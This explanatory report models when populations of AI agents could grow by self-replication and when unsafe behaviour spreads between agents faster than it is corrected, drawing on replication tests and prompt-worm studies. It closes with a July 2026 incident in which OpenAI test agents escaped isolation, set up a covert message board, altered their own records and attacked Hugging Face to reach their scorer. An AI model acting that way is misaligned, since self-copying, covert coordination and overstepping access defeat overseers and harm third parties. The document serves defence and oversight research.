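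The weakest assumption is the one about collaboration, because nobody has published data on how the success rate for adding agents changes with population size. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on two other tasks. The gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of producing working exploits for known flaws, depending on the model's reasoning effort. It was between 0.113 and 0.328 on difficult web searches, a range that would put the critical size in the example between 23 and 45. Many other curves would fit three group sizes equally well, and Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check.

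The critical size also depends on how the agents are assumed to collaborate. If a shared bottleneck limits useful work, the critical size with a gain of 0.035 rises to about 550, and with a gain below about 0.026 no population can grow. A gain of 0.02 could therefore mean a critical size of 5,800 agents or none, depending on the form of collaboration. If agents in large groups hinder one another, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains in capability.

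### How far current systems can copy themselves

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests separate skills that an AI system would need to replicate. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at them less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

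At Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. An AI agent had to break into a machine and leave a working copy of a model there. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused to take part:

| Model | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 6% |
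| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 33% |

For some models, the success rate depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of its runs. Its success rate is 19% if those runs are excluded and 7% if they count as failures. But anyone running an open-weight model can try again with a different request, so refusals offer little protection.

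The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. Opus 4.6 could start a population with a success rate of 81%, but the copies of Qwen it installed would then replicate at Qwen's success rate.

Air and colleagues also had copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B make further copies. The success rates over three rounds were 19%, 9% and 6%, but each round used a different kind of target, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

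The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how agents behave when something keeps shutting them down. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 21 model variants from 2024 to mid-2025 in charge of a service while an automatic process kept removing its copies. The agents already had permission to start copies, so they didn't have to break into anything. Eighteen variants launched a copy in at least some runs, but only seven ever completed the task by setting up a separate deployment that the process could not reach. The best of the seven did so in 70% of runs. Many of the other variants kept adding copies where the process was removing them.

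The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025. But in an earlier Shanghai experiment, summarised by Liu and colleagues, some agents added copies of themselves without explicit instructions when their service was overloaded, while other equally capable models stayed within their limits. A person could also start a population deliberately, and the model's own tendencies would then matter less.

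In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two 2025 studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. One was RepliBench. In the other, according to Air and colleagues, a model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. Uuk and colleagues collected studies only up to August 2025, so their rating leaves out the Palisade test and the worm. Those two are strong evidence that models can copy themselves on an undefended network, but neither tested whether a population can survive its losses on a defended one.

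### From one copy to a growing population

Tests of self-replication usually end once an agent has made a working copy of itself, but R also depends on how many times that copy can try to replicate before someone removes it.

R depends heavily on how many attempts each copy makes, as a rough calculation shows. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts. With a success rate of 6%, it would produce about 14 further copies, which is an R of about 14.

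This estimate is far too high for the real world, because it assumes that every attempt finds a machine like those in the test. Each of those machines had one easy weakness, no defences and processors powerful enough to run the model, and the agents knew where to find them. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the internet is probably the main bottleneck. If only one attempt in a thousand found one, R would fall to about 0.014. The test's success rates are of little use for predicting whether a population would grow until somebody measures how common suitable targets are, how long copies survive on defended networks, and how quickly the supply of targets runs out.

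A model's ability to replicate in a test is easy to confuse with its population's ability to grow by itself. A model can improve from 6% to 81% on a replication test while its copies remain unable to sustain themselves outside the laboratory. A population could also cross its growth threshold with no change in the model's test score if millions more suitable machines came online.

### Testing larger groups before deploying them

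Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. When the system is made up of AI agents, the test usually involves a fixed number of them. Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", in which testers would study whether the number of agents can grow. They would run groups of different sizes in a controlled environment and measure how the success rate for adding agents changes with group size. They would also estimate κ from how many agents the acquired computers could support, and μ from how quickly unauthorised agents get shut down.

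"Population pacing" means increasing the size of deployments gradually and keeping it below the estimated critical size. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to make the results available for outside oversight. They see population pacing as a complement to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal to pace model capabilities.

Increasing the group size gradually would make the estimate less fragile. Going from 16 agents straight to 463 means extrapolating by a factor of 29. A laboratory that doubled the group each time would reach 463 in about five steps and could check the curve at each one. Larger tests would cost more, though, and a group near the critical size would need very reliable containment.

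The laboratory would also have to start again with each new generation of models. With a gain of 0.035 and a required success rate of 20%, the critical size is about 440 if a single agent succeeds 1% of the time. If a single agent from the next generation succeeds 10% of the time, the critical size falls to 29. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. An estimate could therefore be badly out of date within a year.

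Only agents that work together count towards N, so developers could also stay below the critical size by splitting agents into isolated groups. In the example, one group of 10,000 agents would be far above the critical size, but 100 isolated groups of 100 would each be below it. The isolation would have to hold even if the agents tried to get around it, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 incident by setting up their own message board. Agents from different companies could also collaborate, so populations that are each below the critical size might exceed it together.

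Increasing the loss rate by shutting agents down quickly may be more practical than measuring the collaboration gain precisely. Quick shutdowns raise the critical size whatever the gain is, and they help against populations that no laboratory launched. Population pacing works only for developers who adopt it and control where their models run, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can decide how many agents to start.

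## When does unsafe behaviour spread between agents faster than it is corrected?

Unsafe behaviour can spread through a group of agents even if the group isn't growing. An agent may copy a forbidden shortcut from another agent's message, or follow an instruction somebody planted in a shared file, and then pass it on. Here, a case is an agent that has adopted the behaviour, and R is the average number of other agents that pick it up from each case.

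Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, write R as a product of three factors:

R = contacts per agent per hour × chance of adoption at each contact × hours before correction

A contact happens when one agent takes in something another agent produced, such as a message, a file or the output of a tool. Adoption means the receiving agent acts on the unsafe behaviour and passes it on. Correction happens when the agent abandons the behaviour by itself, or when an operator resets or isolates it. If an agent has four contacts an hour, 10% of them lead to adoption, and correction takes five hours, then R is 4 × 0.1 × 5 = 2. Halving any one factor would bring R to the threshold of 1.

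The formula leaves out how often agents come up with unsafe behaviour on their own, because that rate determines how many outbreaks can start but not whether they grow.

### How fast correction has to be

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a self-spreading instruction passes between agents in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. In each of 2,250 trials, an infected agent tried to pass the instruction to a clean one. The clean agent stored the instruction, carried it out and passed it on in 40% of trials with the most resistant of five models and in 84% with the least resistant. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, none had removed the instruction after five restarts.

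Zhang and colleagues then projected an epidemic among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent has five contacts per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, but they had measured neither number. Their formula for R is

R = ln(1 + contacts × adoption) / −ln(1 − share cleaned)

where the logarithms turn rates per cycle into continuous ones. For the most resistant model, the numerator is ln(1 + 5 × 0.4), or 1.10, and the denominator is 0.051, so R is about 21. For the least resistant it is about 32. Zhang and colleagues also ran a scenario with 50% cleaning, which raises the denominator to 0.69 and cuts R to between 1.6 and 2.4. The table adds two higher cleaning rates. The share infected in the long run is 1 − 1/R when R is above 1.

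| Cleaned per cycle | R, most resistant model | R, least resistant model | Infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 32 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 37–58% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0–27% |
| 85% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, frequent cleaning can prevent a large outbreak by itself, although they conclude that it can't. Operators would have to clean more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for the most resistant model, or more than 81% for the least resistant. That sounds feasible if a cycle lasts a day but not if it lasts a minute, and the projection measures time only in cycles.

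R also depends on when cleaning happens within a cycle. Multiplying the three factors assumes that every infected agent finishes a full round of contacts before cleaning. This gives an R of 4 to 8.4 at 50% cleaning, about three times what the logarithmic formula gives with the same inputs. Retries also raise R. The 40% adoption rate allows up to three attempts on each target, and on the first attempt the most resistant model adopted the instruction only 22% of the time. With one attempt per contact and 50% cleaning, R would be 1.07, barely above the threshold.

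Some controls stop the harm without stopping the spread. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the system commands that the instruction called for, harmful actions fell to zero, but R hardly changed: 75% of agents still stored the instruction (down from 79%) and 70% still passed it on (down from 76%). An operator who counted only harmful actions would miss these agents, which Zhang and colleagues call asymptomatic carriers. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox that discards changes to the agent's settings after each session stopped both the harm and the spread. None of the 82 readable configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on the internet had the sandbox switched on.

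Resetting the agents may not be enough either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that never talk to one another. Their users exchange files, and an assistant that reads an infected file may store the file's instruction in memory and copy it into files it writes later. The largest simulations had 30 assistants, three planted files and up to 60 time steps. In one of them, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. It led to 22 of the run's 30 infections, 14 directly and the rest through assistants it had infected. In another run, one line of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation. The time before correction should therefore be measured until somebody removes the files, which may be long after the assistant that wrote them is clean again.

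### A forum that everyone reads

Contacts are easier to limit than adoption in some systems and almost impossible to limit in others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) surveys 15 designs for AI agents that trade on financial markets and uses a simpler formula, in which R is the number of agents that read each message times the chance of adoption. In one design, StockAgent, every agent reads every post on a shared forum, so the number of readers is the number of agents minus one.

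Suppose the chance of adoption is 10.7%. This is the rate at which planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in the test Wang and Saxena used. The last column gives the chance that one compromised agent starts an outbreak that never dies out.

| Agents on the forum | R | Chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 11 | 1.07 | 14% |
| 21 | 2.1 | 85% |
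| 101 | 10.7 | over 99% |

As with the critical size in the previous section, a safe result for six agents would not mean that 21 agents are safe. Making the model ten times more resistant would not help if the forum also became ten times larger.

The 10.7% is probably too high for this purpose, because it counts every agent that followed an instruction, including any that would not have passed it on. The formula also treats readers as independent, but 12 of the 15 designs use models from the GPT-4 family. Agents built on the same model may well react alike to a post, so that nearly all of them adopt the behaviour or nearly none do. The average could still be 10.7%, even though neither outcome is close to it.

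R does not capture another kind of spread at all. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents running a model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, without an attacker. Each agent sold in response to the falling price, which lowered the price for the others. None of them had adopted anything that an operator could correct, so an automatic trading halt and hard limits on losses, both outside the model, helped instead.

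### When contacts are uneven

Most projections assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, which can hide a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which one group of agents writes to shared channels and a more isolated group reads some of its output. The table shows how many new cases one infected agent causes in each group.

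| Infected agent | New cases among networked agents | New cases among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group alone, R is below 1 (0.75 and 0.45), so the behaviour dies out. But each group also passes the behaviour to the other, and the combined R is 1.09 (the largest eigenvalue of the table). Two teams could each test their own agents, correctly conclude that R was below 1, and then push it above 1 by connecting the agents.

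The pattern of connections between agents can affect how behaviour spreads, even if the agents are identical. In an experiment in *Contagion Networks* (2026), three agents passed on preferences about how to evaluate work. The preferences faded when the agents were connected in a chain and grew stronger when each agent was connected to both others. The experiment was very small, and these preferences are much less serious than unsafe actions, but the result suggests that a value of R measured in one network may not apply to another.

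*Share-Borne AI Virus* measures R in its simulations by tracing which assistant's file infected each reader. The longest chain of infection had eight steps, and the instruction reached 60% to 100% of the assistants, depending on the model and the run.

| Model | R, steps 0–15 | Early cases | R, steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 19 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 25 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
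| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 30 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 29 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

R fell below 1 without any correction, because the assistants were running out of uninfected ones to infect. Exposure limited the spread more than adoption did. In the study's smaller simulations, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the instruction 69% to 100% of the time, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. The total number of infections therefore grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two steps, so anyone looking for exponential growth would have missed that R was well above 1.

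### Superspreading makes early estimates unreliable

Of the 318 infected assistants in these runs, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% who infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and measure it with the dispersion parameter k, shown in the last column of the table. A low k means a few cases cause most of the spread, and estimates for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the assistant whose files had the most readers in its run.

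The assistant that infected 19 others is one of the 25 early cases for Kimi-K2.6. Those cases caused 53 infections, which gives the R of 2.12. The other 24 cases caused 34 infections, so R would be 1.4 without that assistant.

If the number of infections per case has mean R and dispersion k, its variance is R + R²/k. For Kimi-K2.6 this is about 14, compared with 2.1 if infections followed a Poisson distribution. With 25 cases, the 95% range for R is therefore about 0.6 to 3.6, which is too wide to establish that R was above 1. Distinguishing an R of 1.2 from an R of 1, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, takes about 165 traced cases without superspreading and about 640 with a k of 0.37.

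Superspreading also makes a dangerous population look safe. Most cases infect nobody, so most outbreaks die out early, even when R is above 1. At an R of 1.5, an outbreak that starts from one agent dies out 42% of the time without superspreading and 81% of the time with a k of 0.37. A company that had seen five separate outbreaks die out might conclude that R was below 1. This would be strong evidence without superspreading, because all five would die out only about 1% of the time at an R of 1.5, but with superspreading it would happen 35% of the time.

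If a few widely read files cause most of the spread, defenders will prevent more infections by screening those files first than by screening the same number at random.

### Agents that are safe until they meet an unsafe one

Wu and colleagues tested how agents behave when they take over work that has already gone wrong. Their benchmark has 20 administrative and technical tasks, in areas such as refunds, software releases and medical privacy. In the ordinary version, the agent got a legitimate task. In another, it got a direct request to do something harmful. In a third, it got the history of an unsafe job one step from completion and was told to continue. The researchers produced these histories with a model whose safeguards had been weakened. A log outside the agent's control recorded whether it carried out the forbidden action.

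| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 never acted harmfully on ordinary tasks. It complied with one in five direct requests to act harmfully, but it finished more than half of the unsafe jobs it took over.

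This matters for forecasting because developers mostly test agents in isolation. Suppose an agent spontaneously starts behaving unsafely in one task out of 100,000. A laboratory that ran 1,000 isolated tasks would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that ran a million tasks a day would have about ten unsafe starts a day. If each affected agent passed its work to five others before correction, and 40% of them adopted the behaviour and passed it on, R would be 2. Isolated tests don't measure R, because it doesn't depend on the rate of unsafe starts. Making agents ten times safer in isolation would cut the starts to about one a day, but R would still be 2.

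If each contact has a 40% chance of passing on the unsafe behaviour, the behaviour spreads faster than it is corrected once each affected agent has more than 2.5 contacts before correction. At 95%, slightly more than one contact is enough.

These thresholds are only illustrations, since the benchmark covered one handover and did not measure whether the agent would have passed the behaviour on. It also presented the unsafe work as the agent's own history, which may influence the agent more than a message from a stranger would. Each model tried each task once, and zero harmful actions in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The gap between ordinary and inherited work is still too large to be due to chance, even for GLM-5.3 Flash, which has the smallest gap.

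An agent can avoid harmful actions without completing its task safely. When Wu and colleagues shortened the inherited history, DeepSeek V4 Flash took no harmful action in 60 runs, but it didn't finish the task safely in any of them. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. Counting those 60 runs as corrections would overestimate how well the agent recovers.

### How much the simulations can prove

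Nobody has observed a natural outbreak of this kind from beginning to end. In all four studies, researchers planted or assumed the first case, and the networks were artificial. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower than in their tests, because other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice strange requests. *Share-Borne AI Virus* gives the attacker an outside server that restores damaged copies of the instruction. In a test on another model without the server, the instruction reached a second assistant in only 30% of runs.

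Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Mind Viruses*. They bred ideas that agents would pass on to one another and concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited". Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. Warnings helped much less in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where the most specific one reduced successful infections from 65% to 37%, probably because the planted instruction was often in the same settings file as the warning and the agents gave both equal authority. Warnings seem to work well against persuasion but poorly once the instruction is in a place the agent trusts.

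Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that ideas change as they spread. After several steps, a message about American dominance had turned into remarks about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. It kept spreading just as well after losing its original point. R can therefore be above 1 for a message and below 1 for its harmful version, so a forecaster has to decide which to count.

The chance of adoption also changes from one model generation to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-5.6 to resist automated attacks that had broken nearly all its models up to GPT-5.5. Luna, a model in the GPT-5.6 family, still had an early R of 1.32 in the simulations with shared files. Finding an instruction that spread among Luna assistants took 4,002 test runs, compared with 109 for the easiest model. Better training made the attack harder but did not rule it out,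 so an adoption rate is valid only for a given model and amount of attacker effort.

### Measurements that would replace the assumptions

| Assumption in the studies | What to measure in real deployments |
|---|---|
| Five contacts per cycle | Which agent reads which message or file, and who wrote it |
| Equal contacts for every agent | How many readers each agent has, especially the most-read ones |
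| Adoption rates from planted attacks | How often agents act on unsafe content in normal traffic and pass it on |
| 5% or 50% cleaning per cycle | Hours from adoption to correction, including the removal of files |
| A planted first case | Unsafe starts per million ordinary tasks |

Wu and colleagues point out that these measurements must come from the same deployment. Multiplying a contact rate from one company by a correction time from another could give the wrong R even if both numbers were accurate. For example, operators might watch the agents with the most readers most closely, in which case the averages would overstate the spread.

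Contacts between agents are the easiest factor to measure. An operator can place a harmless random string in one agent's workspace and check whether it turns up in another's. Wu and colleagues did this with a widely used testing tool for coding agents and found that two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network. Such a test shows only that a path exists, and agents may also find paths that nobody thought to test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents did so with their message board in July 2026.

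Adoption is harder to measure because several agents with the same task may discover the same shortcut independently. Counting those discoveries as transmissions would inflate the estimate of R. To tell the two apart, investigators need records of what each agent read before it changed its behaviour, and a comparison with similar agents that had not read the same material.

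## What did the July 2026 agent incident show about early detection?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible. Both companies have since published accounts, which make this the best-documented real case of unwanted behaviour spreading between agents. The dates in them show how long each warning sign went unrecognised.

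The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents got past their isolation through flaws in shared software, and some altered parts of their own records.

All the agents fetched software packages from the same internal store, and some worked out that they could leave notes there for others to read. The notes grew into a message board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 95% of the agents involved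 ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How long the warnings went unrecognised

Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The last column shows the number of days from each date to 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

| Date | Event | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help | 69 |
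| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board, but the evaluation continues | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the package store | 15 |
| 8 July | A new board appears, one day after evaluations resume | 12 |
| 9 July | Agents break into a customer's workspace at a cloud company | 11 |
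| 11 July | Agents get their first data from Hugging Face's servers | 9 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were | 4 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation | 1 |

OpenAI acknowledged its role publicly on 21 July.

The detection lag depends on which event counts as crossing the threshold. If it was the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face took about two days, over a weekend, to detect it, and OpenAI took nine. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts OpenAI's delay at a week, which fits a count from the end of the attack. If the threshold was crossed when supposedly isolated agents began leaving one another notes, the lag was 69 days, even though people at OpenAI saw the board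 containing the notes after about 14 days.

The time between a warning and the harm matters more for prevention. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and the discoveries of 5 July came six days before. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, about five and a half hours after a later alert. Even that response was slow for an attack in which the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

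OpenAI discovered partly by luck that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which led OpenAI to make the connection, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

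Hugging Face had less information about the agents but recognised the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort through security data and pick out related signals. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

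### Why the early signals led nowhere

OpenAI's systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so a lack of alarms does not explain the delay.

The June alert was for a port sweep, a search for open connections on a network. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to leave each other messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, though the alert probably looked harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI also has not published how many similar earlier alerts had been false alarms, so it is hard to judge how bad the decision was at the time.

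The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it treated the problem as a software flaw. OpenAI took the store offline, replaced it, blocked the known weaknesses and reported one of them to the manufacturer. These steps also erased the old board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents had found another way to leave notes.

OpenAI later discovered that its models had learned to use improvised channels during training. More serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply over one training run, and repairing the store could not undo that. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although other people at OpenAI had seen it weeks earlier.

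OpenAI was already monitoring some of its models' written reasoning, but mostly where staff used them for coding. During the incident, the alerts came from side effects: a port sweep, an outage caused by heavy traffic, and unusual account activity. A group of agents that caused fewer side effects might not have set off any alerts.

The agents did not alert a human either. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered doing so and found between three and six, none of which did. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular actions, but agents with concerns sometimes posted them on the message board.

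OpenAI had alerts but no trigger, meaning a measured or forecast value, set in advance, at which a protective action must begin. A rule to stop the evaluation if isolated agents exchanged messages would have been one. Without a trigger, each group of responders had to decide afresh whether something odd was also dangerous.

### How participation grew

The main board of July began when an agent asked for help with an impossible task. ExploitGym included such tasks by accident, and they gave agents a strong reason to look for shortcuts. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

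Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The first six hours would have been a poor guide to the final number of agents on the board. The board gained 53 agents in the first three hours and 23 in the next three. If each three-hour period had added 43% as many agents as the one before, the total would have levelled off at about 94. If 23 had kept arriving every three hours, it would have reached about 960 by the end of 13 July. The actual total was higher than both, but OpenAI had also started more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

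The attack itself spread faster. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers and another posted a working copy of the method. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, with about 100 joining in the busiest hour.

The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% ever joined the board. Those that joined were mostly stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat. The result is still consistent with Tencent's benchmark, in which agents often continued unsafe work that somebody else had begun.

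Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the program that would score their work, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents had their own reason to attack and learned the method from the board, so reading about a working method may have mattered more than receiving orders.

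### Would it have continued without new launches?

Two interruptions came close to an equivalent of the debris modellers' no-launch test, but OpenAI never ran one. To do so, it would have had to stop launching agents while leaving the board and its users in place.

OpenAI removed the accumulated messages when it replaced the package store on 6 July. A board reappeared on 8 July, about 19 hours after the first agents in the investigators' transcripts started running. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a smaller one a few hours earlier, so at least two groups had started independently within a day. In the previous section's terms, unsafe starts were common, so the board's return is weak evidence about whether R was above 1.

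At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. They came from at least two batches with different starting times, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, although nobody has explained what it was. All eleven agents that seemed most important in coordinating the attack were gone by early that morning. Activity fell and had not recovered by the end of 13 July.

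The decline is only moderate evidence that the growth depended on new launches. A self-sustaining population should have recovered if there were still agents to recruit, but over 90% of the established agents on the board had already joined the attack. Hugging Face also shut the agents out on the 13th, and the attack had produced little that helped deceive the scorer.

The agents' origin provides better evidence. Recruits count as additions in Crawley and Tanaka's model, so the board did add agents, very effectively. But OpenAI had launched all of them, and each had a limited budget. No published account describes agents starting more models on computers they had captured. If OpenAI had stopped all launches on 9 July, the board could have kept recruiting from the agents already running, but activity would have ended when the last budget ran out.

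Up to 13 July, the incident looks like behaviour that spread very quickly among agents supplied from outside, rather than a population that could sustain itself.

However, the notes could outlast the agents. After 13 July, another group rediscovered the board and adopted some of its methods. On 19 July, agents on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain control of the store. Stopping launches for a week would not have reset the system unless somebody had also removed what the agents left behind. The infected files in the previous section's simulations caused the same problem.

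The period after 13 July is much less clear. The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments of their own inside OpenAI after 12 July. The evidence is consistent with this, but only in the sense that nobody has ruled it out. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's cloud clusters. OpenAI's responders shut down six sets of programs that models had started and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The company does not report that any of those programs ran an AI model.

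By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using this family of research models, but they later found another version with little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. Nothing links that version to the agents' activity, but its late discovery shows that a company's list of its own running models can be incomplete.

Records of which processors ran a model between 12 and 29 July, and on whose instructions, would largely settle whether a self-sustaining population ever existed. For the earlier period, the most useful missing data are the size and starting time of each batch. If later batches found the board sooner after launch than earlier ones, the board's growth was probably drawing agents in. If every batch found it at the same rate, the agents were probably discovering it independently. Wijk and colleagues have matched many messages to the agents that wrote and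 read them, so someone could also estimate R for joining the attack, but nobody has published an estimate.

### What OpenAI changed

The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. The most important change for early detection is that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, they would be expected to pause an evaluation like the one on 27 June, which continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, unless they could show that the alert was false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, so a pause should come within about an hour.

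OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, and it has not said how often the system raises false alarms. The June alert gave two weeks' warning, which is much longer than a day. Earlier detection would have helped only if it had led to a different decision.

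OpenAI also reduced the number of contacts between agents by removing the shared package store from the research environment, requiring stronger isolation for risky work and cutting off most outside connections. When the report appeared in August, the company was still developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It was also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page.

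### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders. To check that their transcripts were nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to its author, and succeeded for 99. With a sample of that size, the true share of traceable messages could be as low as about 95%, which is high enough to trust the broad account of 8 to 13 July.

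The investigators found the successful alterations to the agents' records only on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The transcripts available on the first two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30% of the agent activity connected with the attack. If the inquiry had ended a week earlier, it would have understated how serious the incident was.

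OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the final week. The inquiry therefore leaves out the training runs in which the behaviour developed, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the question of why safeguards had failed. The investigators could not run the main research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it withheld some figures on the scale of its experiments that a no-launch analysis needs.

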